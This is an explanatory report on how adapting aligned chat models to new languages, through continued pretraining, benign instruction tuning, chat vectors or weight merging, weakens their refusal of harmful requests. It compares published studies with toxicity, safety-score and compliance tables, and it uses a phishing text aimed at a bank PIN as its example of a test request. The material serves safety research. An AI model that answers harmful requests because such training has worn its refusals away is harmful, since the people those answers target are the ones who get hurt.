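# Safety loss when aligned language models are adapted to new languages

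## How is a chat model adapted to a new language?

A large language model learns to predict the next piece of a text from what comes before it. Most openly released models learned mainly from English, so developers who want a good model for Thai, Hindi, Japanese or Traditional Chinese often train one of these further. The model they start from is called the parent model, and the language they want to add or improve is the adapted language. A regional model is the result of this training, released for a country, region or language group.

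Many parent models are trained to decline dangerous or abusive requests. Further training on the new language can weaken that behaviour even when the new text is harmless, such as Thai news or translated cooking questions. The outcome depends a good deal on which version of the parent the developers start from.

### Base models, chat models and refusal

Developers often release a model in two versions. One, the base model, has only been pretrained. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the model assign a higher probability to each word-piece that actually comes next in the training text. It does this by minimising the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) over the text, where xₜ is the piece at position t. If someone types a question into a base model, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, as in a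 forum. It does not reliably refuse any kind of request.

An aligned chat model is a pretrained language model that has been trained further. Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) gives the usual order: pretraining on public online text, then supervised fine-tuning on requests paired with good answers. A further stage, which *Why Not Transform Chat Large Language Models to Non-English?* (Geng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) calls preference optimisation, uses judgements about which of two answers is better. Both fine-tuning and preference optimisation can teach the model to refuse. Some of the example requests are harmful and are paired with refusals, and some of the comparisons rank a refusal above a helpful reply. The same weights encode refusal, grammar and factual knowledge, so any later training that changes them can also change refusal.

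Chat models also need a chat template, a set of special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins.

A model's refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that it declines, and its compliance rate (which some papers call the attack success rate) is the share that it answers as asked. For example, if a tester asks in Thai for a text message that will trick an elderly woman into giving up her bank PIN, declining counts towards the refusal rate and writing the message counts towards the compliance rate. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a model with poor Thai may produce something that is neither a refusal nor the requested message. Geng and colleagues, who had people judge answers to harmful requests in Thai, kept a separate category for unclear ones. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request, such as the woman's grandson asking how to warn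 her about such messages. It matters for measurement because a model that declined everything would be useless but still have a perfect refusal rate.

Most of the training that produces refusal is in English. Geng and colleagues note that English makes up the majority of chat models' training data, and that developers rarely publish their expensive post-training data even when they release the model. *IndicGuard* (2026), which presents a safety classifier for Indian languages, says that most large safety datasets rest on Western norms and English phrasing. Smaller languages have little post-training data of any kind. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Aya Dataset, a public multilingual collection of instructions, has 472 human-annotated examples in Burmese. A regional developer therefore cannot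 simply repeat the parent model's safety training after changing the model, and usually has no equivalent data in the adapted language.

### Why developers start from an existing model

The main reason to adapt an existing model rather than train a new one is the shortage of text in the new language. ELYZA, a Japanese company, explained this choice when it released a Japanese version of Llama 2 in 2023 (translated into English by Fukuda in *Explanation of Japanese LLM "ELYZA-japanese-Llama-2-7b" released by ELYZA (Pretraining)*). Meta had pretrained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), of which only about 2 billion, or 0.1%, were Japanese. ELYZA doubted that a model trained from scratch on the available Japanese text could match one trained on so much English. It therefore continued training Llama 2 on 18 billion tokens of Japanese, less than 1% of the original training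 volume. One pass over this text took between a day and a day and a half on 64 machines, each with four V100 processors, which were already old.

Later projects are larger but still take much less compute than pretraining from scratch. AI Singapore, a national research programme, builds the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages. Ng, Nguyen and colleagues report in *SEA-LION* that, for version 3, they continued pretraining on 200 billion tokens, which took about six days for the Llama version and ten for the Gemma version on a cluster of eight machines.

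Starting from an English-centred parent has a drawback in how the model splits words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and text that the vocabulary covers badly breaks into many small pieces. In Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, "Hello" is a single token, while the Japanese character for "meat" takes three, one for each byte of its computer encoding. A model generates one token per step, so a user in a badly covered language waits longer and pays more for the same sentence. Yamaguchi and colleagues report that Qwen2.5, a Chinese model family, needs 3.48 times as many steps for Amharic with its standard vocabulary.

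The common remedy is vocabulary expansion, which Yamaguchi and colleagues describe step by step. The developer trains a separate tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, on text in the adapted language, then picks the k most frequent tokens in its vocabulary that the parent lacks (10,000 is typical). The parent has one table of vectors for input tokens and another for output tokens, so both must grow from |V| to |V| + k entries, where |V| is the size of the old vocabulary. Each new entry starts as the average of the entries for the pieces into which the parent used to split that token. If the parent split a word into three pieces with vectors e₁, e₂ and e₃, the new token for the whole word starts at (e₁ + e₂ + e₃)/3. These averages are only reasonable first guesses, and the model still has to learn the new tokens from a large amount of text.

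For a "fast" variant of its model, ELYZA trained a Japanese tokenizer with 15,000 tokens and merged it with Llama 2's, for a total vocabulary of 45,043. Generation became about 1.8 times faster, and text that would have taken 30 billion tokens took only 16 billion.

Newer parent models need vocabulary expansion less often. The Swallow team, a Japanese group at the Institute of Science Tokyo and the research institute AIST, expanded the vocabularies of Llama 2 and Mistral but not that of Llama 3, according to its *Llama 3 Swallow* page. AI Singapore likewise found that the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3 needed no changes for version 4 of SEA-LION, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*. The Amharic figure is a reason not to generalise from this, because it involves Qwen2.5, which already has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens.

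### Four routes, and what becomes of the safety training

Developers can adapt a parent model by continuing to pretrain its chat version or by instruction-tuning that version, both of which alter the parent's safety training. They can also continue pretraining the base version and then teach it to chat themselves, which discards the parent's safety training. A fourth method is to combine the weights of several models, which carries over some or all of the safety training.

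Strictly, erosion means that a model already refused harmful requests and later training weakened that refusal. A regional model built on a base model may well answer more harmful requests than the parent's chat version, but it didn't start with the chat version's refusal behaviour. Its developers can fairly be criticised for adding too little refusal training of their own. A comparison between a regional model and "Llama" or "Gemma" can therefore indicate either erosion or too little added refusal training, depending on the starting checkpoint (the saved version of the weights).

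### Continued pretraining of the chat model

Here the developer resumes next-token training of the released chat model on plain text in the new language. Web pages and encyclopaedia articles have no user and assistant turns, so Yamaguchi and colleagues removed the chat template for this phase and put it back only when they used the model. The model is therefore trained to predict Japanese or Thai prose for billions of tokens, with hardly any examples of answering a request, let alone declining one.

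ELYZA started from Llama 2's chat version to keep as much as possible of its instruction following and output safety, according to Fukuda's translation. The same reasoning would favour the chat version of any parent, and ELYZA also started its later Llama-3-ELYZA-JP-8B from a chat model. But any further training could weaken the safety training the chat model already has.

ELYZA knew that a model can lose an earlier ability when it trains on something else, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It tried a standard precaution, making 2.5% of the training mix English text, English instructions and Japanese-English translations. After instruction tuning, the model performed worse than it did without the precaution, possibly because English words were appearing in its Japanese answers. ELYZA did not use this mixture for the released model.

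Ng and colleagues write in the SEA-LION paper that continued pretraining "eroded" the instruction following of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although a quarter of their training text was English. The original model scored 77.0 on IFEval, an English test of whether a model obeys explicit constraints on its answer. After continued pretraining and a first round of instruction tuning, the adapted model scored 62.9. The tuning had added 3.9 points, so the score before it was about 59, a loss of some 18 points. IFEval does not test refusal, so this loss is at most a reason to suspect that refusal weakened too. Still, both abilities come from post-training, and continued pretraining trained neither.

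Developers can limit how much of the parent model they change. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained only the token tables and the top two and bottom two layers. Geng and colleagues used LoRA, a method that freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a small correction to it, so that an input h produces Wh + BAh, where B and A are two thin matrices with far fewer numbers than W. A large enough correction can still override the effect of the frozen weights. After 11 billion tokens of Thai text, the model had forgotten much of its English chat ability, and the team had to add a separate recovery step.

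### Continued pretraining of the base model, then the developer's own tuning

One way to adapt a chat model is to start from its base version, continue pretraining on the new language, and then run a complete instruction-tuning stage. Geng and colleagues give the Thai model Typhoon as an example. The first 8B chat model in the Swallow team's *Llama 3.1 Swallow* (2024) series was also built this way.

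*SeaLLMs 3* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2024), from Alibaba's DAMO Academy, limits training to a small part of the Qwen2 foundation model. The team looked for the parts of the network that respond to one language in particular, which earlier work had put at about 0.1% of all parameters. They trained only those parts, producing a separate model for each language, and then merged the models. They left the parts specific to English and Chinese alone to protect the parent model's strongest languages.

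The parent's safety training plays no role here, since it exists only in the chat version that the developer did not use. Refusal has to come from the new instruction data. Zhang and colleagues wrote some for the purpose, covering general moral principles as well as matters that are sensitive in particular countries. (They also trained the model to decline questions about things that do not exist. That is a guard against invented facts and has little to do with harmful requests.)

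An adapted model may also learn refusal from another model's answers. The Swallow team translated real user prompts into Japanese, had a strong open chat model answer them, and kept the answers that an automatic judge scored highest. If the answering model declined a harmful prompt and the judge scored that refusal highest, the adapted model would learn to decline too. How often this happens depends on the prompts and the judge, and the process is much less deliberate than the one that taught the parent model to refuse.

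### Instruction tuning of the chat model

A developer can also skip the plain text and train the chat model directly on requests and answers in the adapted language. Native speakers write some of these data, but translation is far cheaper. Geng and colleagues trained on translated data after a round of continued pretraining. They took 50,000 English requests from the public Alpaca dataset, had the original chat model answer them, and translated the requests and answers with Google Translate. Yamaguchi and colleagues caution that machine-translated chat data do not consistently work.

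This route also alters the parent model's safety training, in one respect more directly than training on plain text does. It uses the chat template and trains the model on the assistant's turn, where a refusal would appear. If nearly all the examples show a helpful answer, the model is repeatedly trained to comply.

Researchers knew of this danger in English before anyone studied it across languages. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) reports that Llama 2-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo both complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning on ordinary English instruction data. The increase was smaller than after fine-tuning on harmful examples.

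A recent regional model comes close to this route. AI Singapore's May 2026 model card, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, describes a model made without continued pretraining from Qwen3.6-27B, which already had chat and reasoning modes. Its developers used distillation, training the model to match the next-token probabilities of a much larger Qwen model on instruction data in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. They then merged models.

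### Combining weights

The fourth route treats chat ability as something a developer can add or blend by arithmetic. If θ stands for all of a model's weights, the chat vector is θ(chat) − θ(base), the total change that post-training made to the parent. The developer continues pretraining on the base model and then adds this difference to the outcome:

θ(new chat model) = θ(adapted base) + [θ(chat) − θ(base)]

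The difference between the parent's chat and base weights contains everything post-training changed, so all the weight changes from safety training carry over. They may not work equally well in the adapted model. Geng and colleagues point out that the vector comes from English-centred models, and their own Thai version sometimes answered only in English. The method also needs both the base and chat versions of the parent, and some developers release only one. Yamaguchi and colleagues report that Microsoft withheld the base versions of Phi-3 and Phi-4 for safety reasons.

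Model merging doesn't need a base version of the model. The simplest form takes a weighted average of the parent chat model and the adapted one, (1 − α)θ(parent) + αθ(adapted). The weight α ranges from 0, which gives the parent, to 1, which gives the adapted model, and values in between carry over part of the safety training. Vocabulary expansion makes the two models' token tables different sizes, so Yamaguchi and colleagues left them out of the average. Both techniques are now also used to restore lost refusals.

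### The ancestry of six regional models

Developers often use "base model" for whatever model they started from, so the term alone doesn't show which route they took. ELYZA's account uses it for Llama 2's chat version, and Google DeepMind uses it for Gemma 3 27B IT, the instruction-tuned parent of SEA-LION v4. In the table below, "base" means pretraining only.

| Regional model | Starting checkpoint | Training steps | Parent's safety training | Source |
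|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELYZA-japanese-Llama-2-7b (instruct version) | Llama-2-7b-chat (chat) | Continued pretraining on 18 billion Japanese tokens; instruction tuning | Altered | Fukuda |
| Llama-SEA-LION-v3-8B-IT | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (chat) | Continued pretraining on 200 billion tokens; two rounds of instruction tuning; preference tuning; three merges | Altered, then partly restored by merging | Ng and colleagues |
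| Gemma-SEA-LION-v3-9B-IT | Gemma-2-9B (base) | As above, with two merges | Discarded, then partly brought in by merging | Ng and colleagues |
| SeaLLMs-v3-7B-Chat | Qwen2 foundation model (base) | Training of language-specific parts; merging; two-stage instruction tuning with its own safety data | Discarded | Zhang and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B Instruct v0.3 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (chat) | Continued pretraining on about 200 billion tokens; instruction tuning on synthetic Japanese data | Altered | Swallow team |
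| Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT | Qwen3.6-27B (chat) | Distillation from a larger Qwen model; merging | Altered | AI Singapore |

In practice, these routes can mix, as they do in the two SEA-LION v3 models. The Gemma version starts from a base model, which has no safety training to lose, but Ng and colleagues then added some of Google's safety training by merging in Gemma-2-9B-IT, Google's chat version. They merged the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct back into the Llama version twice. Their stated aims were to reduce forgetting and recover helpfulness, so any return of refusal behavior would have been a side effect.

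The Swallow entry is less certain than the others because the project's page is inconsistent about the starting model. According to the release notes, v0.2 of the 8B chat model switched from starting with a base model to starting with a chat model, and v0.3 changed only the instruction tuning. The general recipe on the same page still names the base model. The Swallow team's *Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B Instruct v0.3* model card gives the size of the pretraining run and describes the tuning data as synthetic and specially built for Japanese.

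The model card for the Qwen-based SEA-LION warns that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and tells users to do their own safety tuning. Its parent was already a chat model, so the warning probably means that AI Singapore added no safety training of its own and does not guarantee how much of Qwen's remains.

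## What does further pretraining on new-language text do to safety?

In *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, Li and Lee (2024) found that continued pretraining on a billion tokens of ordinary Chinese text made Llama 2's chat model write much more hateful text when prompted in Chinese, but hardly any more when prompted in English. Yamaguchi and colleagues adapted newer models to seven languages, and most of the adapted models scored better than the originals on translated safety tests.

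The two teams measured different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Neither team ran the most direct test, which is to send the adapted model harmful requests and count how many it declines.

### Toxicity, truthfulness and refusal

Li and Lee's main safety test uses ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection of toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups. They put each statement into the chat template as a user message and let the model reply in up to 512 tokens. The score is the percentage of replies that a classifier marks as toxic. For the Chinese version, they translated the statements with Google Translate. The classifier only handles English, so they also translated the replies back. Translation probably removes some slurs and may make some harmless phrases sound worse.

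A model can easily do well on toxicity and badly on refusals, or the reverse. A model that complies with the earlier request for a message to trick a woman out of her bank PIN will write something polite, perhaps in the voice of a helpful bank clerk, which a toxicity classifier is unlikely to flag. ToxiGen's prompts, on the other hand, are statements and need not ask for anything, so a model that repeats a hateful statement back to the user gets a bad score without having complied with a request. The two measures overlap mainly where a user wants hateful text, which is only one of the things that safety training covers.

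Their other main test, TruthfulQA, has even less to do with refusal. It consists of questions on which many people hold false beliefs, for example about what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. Each question comes with a set T of true answers and a set F of false ones. In the version that Li and Lee used, the model writes nothing. They add up the probability p(a | q) that it assigns to each answer a, given the question q:

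score = Σ p(a | q) over T ÷ [Σ p(a | q) over T + Σ p(a | q) over F]

If the true answers have a total probability of 0.02 and the false ones 0.03, the score is 40%. A model can score well on this measure and still give bomb-making instructions to anyone who asks for them.

### One billion tokens of Traditional Chinese

Li and Lee continued pretraining Llama-2-7b-chat, updating all its weights, on one billion tokens of Traditional Chinese from websites and news pages. Each update used 4 million tokens, so the run took only about 250 updates. They then compared the resulting model with Llama-2-7b-chat and with the base model, Llama-2-7b.

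| Test | Base model | Parent chat model | After Chinese pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic replies, English prompts | 20.30% | 0.03% | 0.05% |
| Toxic replies, Chinese prompts | 24.80% | 0.22% | 5.74% |
| TruthfulQA, English | 39.0 | 44.6 | 40.2 |
| TruthfulQA, Chinese | 45.9 | 49.7 | 48.5 |
| Sentiment of replies, English | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Sentiment of replies, Chinese | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.34 |

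Comparison with the base model gives a rough idea of how much of the parent's post-training has been lost. Toxicity with Chinese prompts rose 26-fold, but that is only about 22% of the way back to the base model's level. TruthfulQA shows the opposite pattern between languages, with the English score falling about 79% of the way back to the base model and the Chinese score about 32%. The damage therefore isn't always confined to the new language.

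For the sentiment scores, the model continues sentence openings from BOLD, a set drawn from Wikipedia about race, gender, religion, politics and professions, and a rule-based tool rates how positive the continuations are. The adapted model's text was less positive in both languages, especially Chinese. This is weak evidence about safety, since training on a billion tokens of web pages and news may only have made the model's tone flatter.

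The model's factual knowledge hardly changed. Its score on MMLU, a broad English exam, rose from 46.6 to 49.1, and its score on a Chinese exam translated into traditional characters rose from 32.9 to 33.4. This suggests that the toxicity result is not just due to a general loss of ability.

Li and Lee also gave the models 2,000 sentences from TED talks and checked the language of the replies. The parent replied to Chinese sentences in English 99% of the time, whereas the adapted model replied in Chinese 83.5% of the time. The parent's toxicity figure of 0.22% for Chinese prompts therefore probably describes English replies, and doesn't show that the parent was safe when writing in Chinese, which it almost never did. The adaptation may have weakened the safety training, or it may have led the model to write in a language that the safety training had barely reached. A hateful reply is equally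 harmful to the reader in either case, but the second would not strictly be erosion.

The adapted model also repeated itself more than its parent. Li and Lee measured the share of four-token sequences in the combined prompt and reply that were duplicates. With Chinese prompts, this rose from 10% for the parent to 55% for the adapted model, although the share in the Chinese training text was only 14%. With English prompts, it rose from 8% to 14%. Because the measure includes the prompt, a model that echoes the user scores high on it, and a model that echoes a hateful ToxiGen statement would probably also score high on toxicity. Some of the 5.74% could therefore be parroting, but Li and Lee didn't separate parroted replies from new hateful text.

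### Freezing layers and training small adapters

Li and Lee tried ten ways of limiting the damage, all on the same Chinese text. Each layer of Llama 2 has an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward module, which then processes each position separately. In six of the ten methods, they froze the first ten layers, the last ten, or one kind of module in every layer.

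In the other four, Li and Lee froze the whole model and trained a small add-on, or adapter. For one adapter, they applied LoRA, the low-rank correction that Geng and colleagues used for Thai, to two of the attention matrices in each layer. The other, (IA)³, multiplies some of the model's internal signals by learned numbers, of which it has only 614,400. They trained each adapter at the ordinary learning rate (the size of each update) and at one ten times higher.

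The table lists the variants by how often they replied in Chinese to Chinese TED sentences.

| Variant | Weights trained | Replies in Chinese | Toxic replies, Chinese prompts | TruthfulQA, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, no further training | none | 0.95% | 0.22% | 44.6 |
| (IA)³ | 0.009% | 1.10% | 0.17% | 44.2 |
| (IA)³, higher learning rate | 0.009% | 4.05% | 0.11% | 43.0 |
| LoRA | 0.062% | 28.85% | 0.79% | 43.6 |
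| Attention frozen | 68% | 58.50% | 3.15% | 41.6 |
| Only feed-forward trained | 64% | 58.60% | 3.39% | 41.3 |
| Only attention trained | 32% | 61.95% | 3.27% | 40.8 |
| Feed-forward frozen | 36% | 63.80% | 3.31% | 40.9 |
| Last ten layers frozen | 70% | 76.25% | 4.69% | 40.4 |
| Everything trained | 100% | 83.50% | 5.74% | 40.2 |
| First ten layers frozen | 70% | 89.20% | 7.12% | 41.7 |
| LoRA, higher learning rate | 0.062% | 90.85% | 7.97% | 42.5 |

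Toxicity and the share of Chinese replies rise almost together. The (IA)³ models look the safest and were less toxic than even the parent, but they still replied to nearly all Chinese prompts in English and scored slightly below the parent on the translated Chinese exam. They would be failures for a developer who wanted a Chinese chat model, and their low toxicity may only mean that further pretraining changed them very little.

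LoRA trained the same 0.062% of the weights at both learning rates, but 0.79% of replies were toxic at the ordinary rate and 7.97% at the higher one, the worst result in the study. A small adapter therefore does not preserve safety by itself. The safety loss seems to depend on how much the training changes the model's behaviour.

A rough calculation suggests that toxicity rose not only because more of the replies were in Chinese, but also because the more thoroughly adapted models' Chinese replies were more often toxic. If English replies are almost never toxic, dividing the toxic share of all replies by the Chinese share gives the toxic share of the Chinese replies. That comes to about 2.7% for LoRA at the ordinary rate, 5.4% with attention frozen, 6.9% with everything trained and 8.8% for LoRA at the higher rate. These figures would be about equal if only the mix of languages had changed.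 The calculation is crude because the language shares come from TED sentences and the toxicity from ToxiGen statements.

No variant replied mostly in Chinese while keeping toxicity near the parent model's level, and Li and Lee concluded that straightforward methods do not solve the problem. Their study covers one language and one parent model from 2023, so it is best read as an early warning. Newer parent models have had different safety training and usually much more exposure to other languages.

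### ElChat: seven languages and newer parents

Yamaguchi and colleagues adapted two later models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each to Amharic, Bengali, Burmese, Gujarati, Sinhala, Tamil and Telugu, with up to 250,000 web documents per language and 500 million tokens of training. They added 10,000 tokens to the vocabulary and trained only the token tables and the two layers at each end of the model.

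Their method, ElChat, adds two repairs after this training. The first is to merge the adapted model with its parent, layer by layer. They use spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between two sets of weights where an ordinary average would follow a straight line. If w₀ is a layer's weights in the parent, w₁ the same weights in the adapted model, and Ω the angle between them, the merged weights are

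w = [sin((1 − α)Ω) / sin Ω] w₀ + [sin(αΩ) / sin Ω] w₁

As in the simple average described earlier, a larger α favours the adapted model. Yamaguchi and colleagues set α to 0.7 in the outermost layers, which must work with the new token tables, and to 0.5 in the adjacent layers. They had not trained the layers in between, so merging leaves those the same as in the parent. An ordinary weighted average worked about as well.

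ElChat's second repair restores the chat template's special tokens, such as the one that opens the user's turn. Each has its own entries in the model's input and output token tables. The plain training text contains none of these tokens, but training still updates the tables, which may damage their entries. ElChat therefore copies the parent's entries for these tokens back into the adapted model.

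Both repairs helped the models follow English instructions. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit constraints on its answer, Llama 3.1 fell from 73% to an average of 34% after the training and recovered to 47% with ElChat. Copying alone left the score at 34%, and merging alone raised it to 39%.

Yamaguchi and colleagues measured safety with TruthfulQA, ToxiGen and ImplicitHate (a collection of veiled hate speech), all translated into the seven languages. For the last two, they calculated a "safety score" instead of having the models write replies. They define this score as how likely the model is to produce benign sentences over harmful ones, as a percentage. Higher scores are better on all three tests. The table gives averages over the seven languages and includes the chat vector, which adds the parent's post-training changes to an adapted base model.

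| Model | Qwen2.5: TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5: ToxiGen | Qwen2.5: ImplicitHate | Llama 3.1: TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1: ToxiGen | Llama 3.1: ImplicitHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent chat model | 36 | 9 | 9 | 36 | 9 | 9 |
| Further pretraining, old vocabulary | 53 | 14 | 14 | 46 | 14 | 15 |
| Further pretraining, new vocabulary | 56 | 20 | 18 | 22 | 20 | 19 |
| ElChat | 56 | 16 | 15 | 37 | 15 | 13 |
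| Chat vector, new vocabulary | 56 | 22 | 20 | 25 | 19 | 16 |

Most adapted models scored higher than the models they were adapted from. The two exceptions were on TruthfulQA with Llama 3.1, where the average fell by 14 points after further pretraining with the new vocabulary and by 11 points with the chat vector. Yamaguchi and colleagues interpret ElChat's small gain on the same test as a sign that ElChat is more robust.

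However, the TruthfulQA scores behind these averages varied widely between languages. With the old vocabulary, Llama 3.1 scored 0% after training on Amharic or Tamil, 6% after Bengali, 80% after Burmese and 94% after Sinhala. These extremes more plausibly reflect a quirk in how the models responded to the answer format than real differences in truthfulness. If so, neither the falls of 11 and 14 points nor the gains mean very much.

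### Why merging with the parent lowered the scores

ElChat did worse than plain further pretraining with the new vocabulary on ToxiGen and ImplicitHate. Tests on Llama 3.1 that removed one of ElChat's repairs at a time suggest that the merging step is the cause. The adapted model averaged 20 on ToxiGen with no repairs, 20 with only the copying, 16 with only the merging and 15 with both. Yamaguchi and colleagues explain that the parent model had the lowest scores, so merging it back in lowered the adapted model's scores.

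This makes sense arithmetically, but it is strange for a safety score. The parent is the only model in the comparison whose safety training is intact. If the score reflected that training, the parent should rank near the top and merging with it should help.

The absolute scores are also odd. By the stated definition, a model with no preference between benign and harmful sentences would presumably score about 50%. The parent models scored 9%, which would mean that two widely used chat models strongly favour the hateful sentences. More likely, the two sets of sentences differ in some other way, such as length or how naturally they translate, and that difference affects the sentences' probability more than their content does.

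The scores may largely reflect how a model handles the language. Adding the new vocabulary raised the average ToxiGen score from 14 to 20 in both model families. A new vocabulary changes how many tokens a sentence splits into, which changes the sentence's probability.

Results from a smaller experiment with Qwen3 14B fit this explanation. Qwen3 officially supports Bengali and Telugu but not Amharic. Further pretraining with the old vocabulary raised its ToxiGen score from 11 to 16 in Amharic, but lowered it from 13 to 10 in Bengali and from 8 to 7 in Telugu. With the new vocabulary, the score rose to between 23 and 29 in all three languages. This evidence is suggestive at best. The base models' safety scores would have been a good check, but Yamaguchi and colleagues ran these tests only on models that use a chat template.

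### Do the two studies conflict?

The results from Li and Lee and from Yamaguchi and colleagues probably do not conflict, or at least these numbers cannot establish that they do. Both studies use ToxiGen, but Li and Lee had a classifier judge what the model wrote, while Yamaguchi and colleagues compared the probabilities of existing sentences. The same adapted model could assign benign Telugu sentences a higher relative probability than its parent did and also write more hateful replies to Telugu prompts. The TruthfulQA figures are not directly comparable either, since Li and Lee report a share of probability and Yamaguchi and colleagues report accuracy.

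The training also differed, in that Li and Lee's main run updated every weight in the model and used twice as many tokens. Yamaguchi and colleagues updated only four layers and left the middle of the network unchanged. If refusal depends mainly on the middle layers, their models may have kept most of their refusal behavior. But those models also lost about half of their English instruction following, so leaving the middle layers unchanged did not preserve the effects of post-training in general. The parent models and languages differ as well, so the results can't be attributed to any one difference.

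Li and Lee's toxicity figures are stronger evidence about safety than the ElChat safety scores. They come from actual replies, and the gap between the base model (24.80%) and its chat version (0.22%) suggests that the measure responds to post-training, though the switch to English replies may account for some of the gap. The ElChat scores have no such check, so they are poor grounds for telling a developer that further pretraining makes a model safer.

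### What later work has tested

The closest thing to a refusal test on newer models is in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates* (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2025), from the group that developed ElChat. The researchers continued pretraining the 7B and 13B chat versions of OLMo 2, an open model family, on 200 million tokens each of Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo. They then tested the adapted models on the Tülu 3 safety evaluation suite, a set of English tests, and averaged the results into a single score.

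When all the weights were trained, the average score fell from 85.1 to 79.7 for the 7B model and from 82.1 to 73.7 for the 13B model. Scores fell for every language, by widely varying amounts.

| Language of the training text | 7B safety score (parent: 85.1) | 13B safety score (parent: 82.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nepali | 77.0 | 74.5 |
| Kyrgyz | 79.1 | 71.0 |
| Amharic | 80.0 | 79.2 |
| Hausa | 80.7 | 65.7 |
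| Igbo | 81.6 | 78.2 |

The 13B model was not more robust than the 7B model, and it lost 16 points when trained on Hausa. Hausa was one of the milder cases for the 7B model, so there doesn't seem to be a simple ranking of languages by risk. The amount of text probably matters, since a 7B model trained on 20 million tokens of Igbo scored 83.5, between the scores of the parent model and the model trained on ten times as much.

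On the broader suite, OLMo 2's English safety fell with all five languages, so Li and Lee's English figures may not mean that English safety survives this kind of training. Their adapted model wrote almost no toxic text when prompted in English, but Llama 2's chat model started so close to zero on that test that a moderate weakening might not show.

Safety still fell by much less than instruction following. Over the same five languages, the 7B model's IFEval score fell from 67.5 to 45.6 and the 13B model's from 76.3 to 44.8. The 7B model lost about a third of its IFEval score and 6% of its safety score. IFEval losses, such as those AI Singapore reported for its Llama model, are therefore a poor guide to the size of any safety loss.

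When Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the Igbo experiment with a newer model, OLMo 3 7B (released in November 2025), its safety score fell only from 78.6 to 77.8. It also kept far more of its ability to follow instructions, scoring 71.7 on IFEval, compared with 36.9 for the adapted OLMo 2. This may mean that the effects of recent post-training are harder to undo. But the result covers only one model and one language, and adapting to Igbo had already done the least harm to OLMo 2 7B.

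The suite's average is not a refusal rate, and all of its prompts are in English. A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that counts refusals of harmful requests in the adapted language after continued pretraining alone. Geng and colleagues tested their Thai model with harmful requests, but it had also gone through instruction tuning and a recovery step, so the effect of continued pretraining is hard to isolate. Scoring such a test is also harder in a low-resource language. Yamaguchi and colleagues avoided using language models to judge answers in the adapted languages because earlier work had found such judges unreliable in Amharic, and human judges who read Amharic or Igbo cost more than an automatic classifier.

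## What does harmless instruction tuning in a new language do to refusal?

In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tuned six small chat models on the same 1,000 harmless examples in nine languages, then counted how many harmful requests the models answered. Compliance with harmful requests often rose, in one case fourfold, but fell in some models. It sometimes fell in English while rising in the tuning language, or the reverse.

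### The experiment

The six models are the chat versions of Gemma 3 (1 and 4 billion weights), Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion) and Qwen3 (0.6 and 4 billion). Hawkins and colleagues chose small models because people can easily fine-tune them and run them on their own devices.

The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 English requests with answers, modelled on Dolly, a public instruction dataset. They checked by hand that none touched on safety. Gemini then translated the set into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. Since the content is the same in every language, any difference between the tuned models should come from the language or the quality of the translation. Native speakers checked a tenth of each translated set and judged 17% of the Irish sample inaccurate, but no more than 2% of the sample in any other language.

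The team tuned the models with LoRA and multiplied its correction, BAh, by a ratio α/r, where r is the number of columns in B and α is a constant that the developer picks. A larger ratio gives the correction more weight. The main runs used a ratio of 8 and one pass over the data, and the team repeated some of them with a ratio of 2. For each language, they trained three copies that differed only in the random seed and averaged the results.

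The harmful requests came from SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 English prompts on 44 topics. Google Translate translated them into the other eight languages, and native speakers rewrote any prompt whose meaning had changed. Each tuned model was tested only in English and its own tuning language. A translation model translated the non-English replies into English, and the benchmark's automatic judge, based on Mistral-7B, marked each reply as complying or not. In a manual check, the back-translation kept the meaning of at least 91% of replies in six of the languages but only 74% in Irish and Tagalog, so the results for those two are less reliable.

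### Gemma 3 1B in English, Portuguese and Hindi

Gemma 3 1B changed more than any other model. The table shows its compliance rate before and after tuning in the main setting.

| Tuning language | Tested in English | Tested in Portuguese | Tested in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (parent model) | 30.2% | 17.7% | 16.6% |
| English | 65.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Portuguese | 72.0% | 60.3% | not tested |
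| Hindi | 76.8% | not tested | 42.0% |

Tuning on English alone more than doubled the model's compliance in English, and using Portuguese or Hindi instead added only 7 to 11 points. Most of the damage in the English column therefore comes from fine-tuning on harmless data in any language, which fits the 2023 finding on English data.

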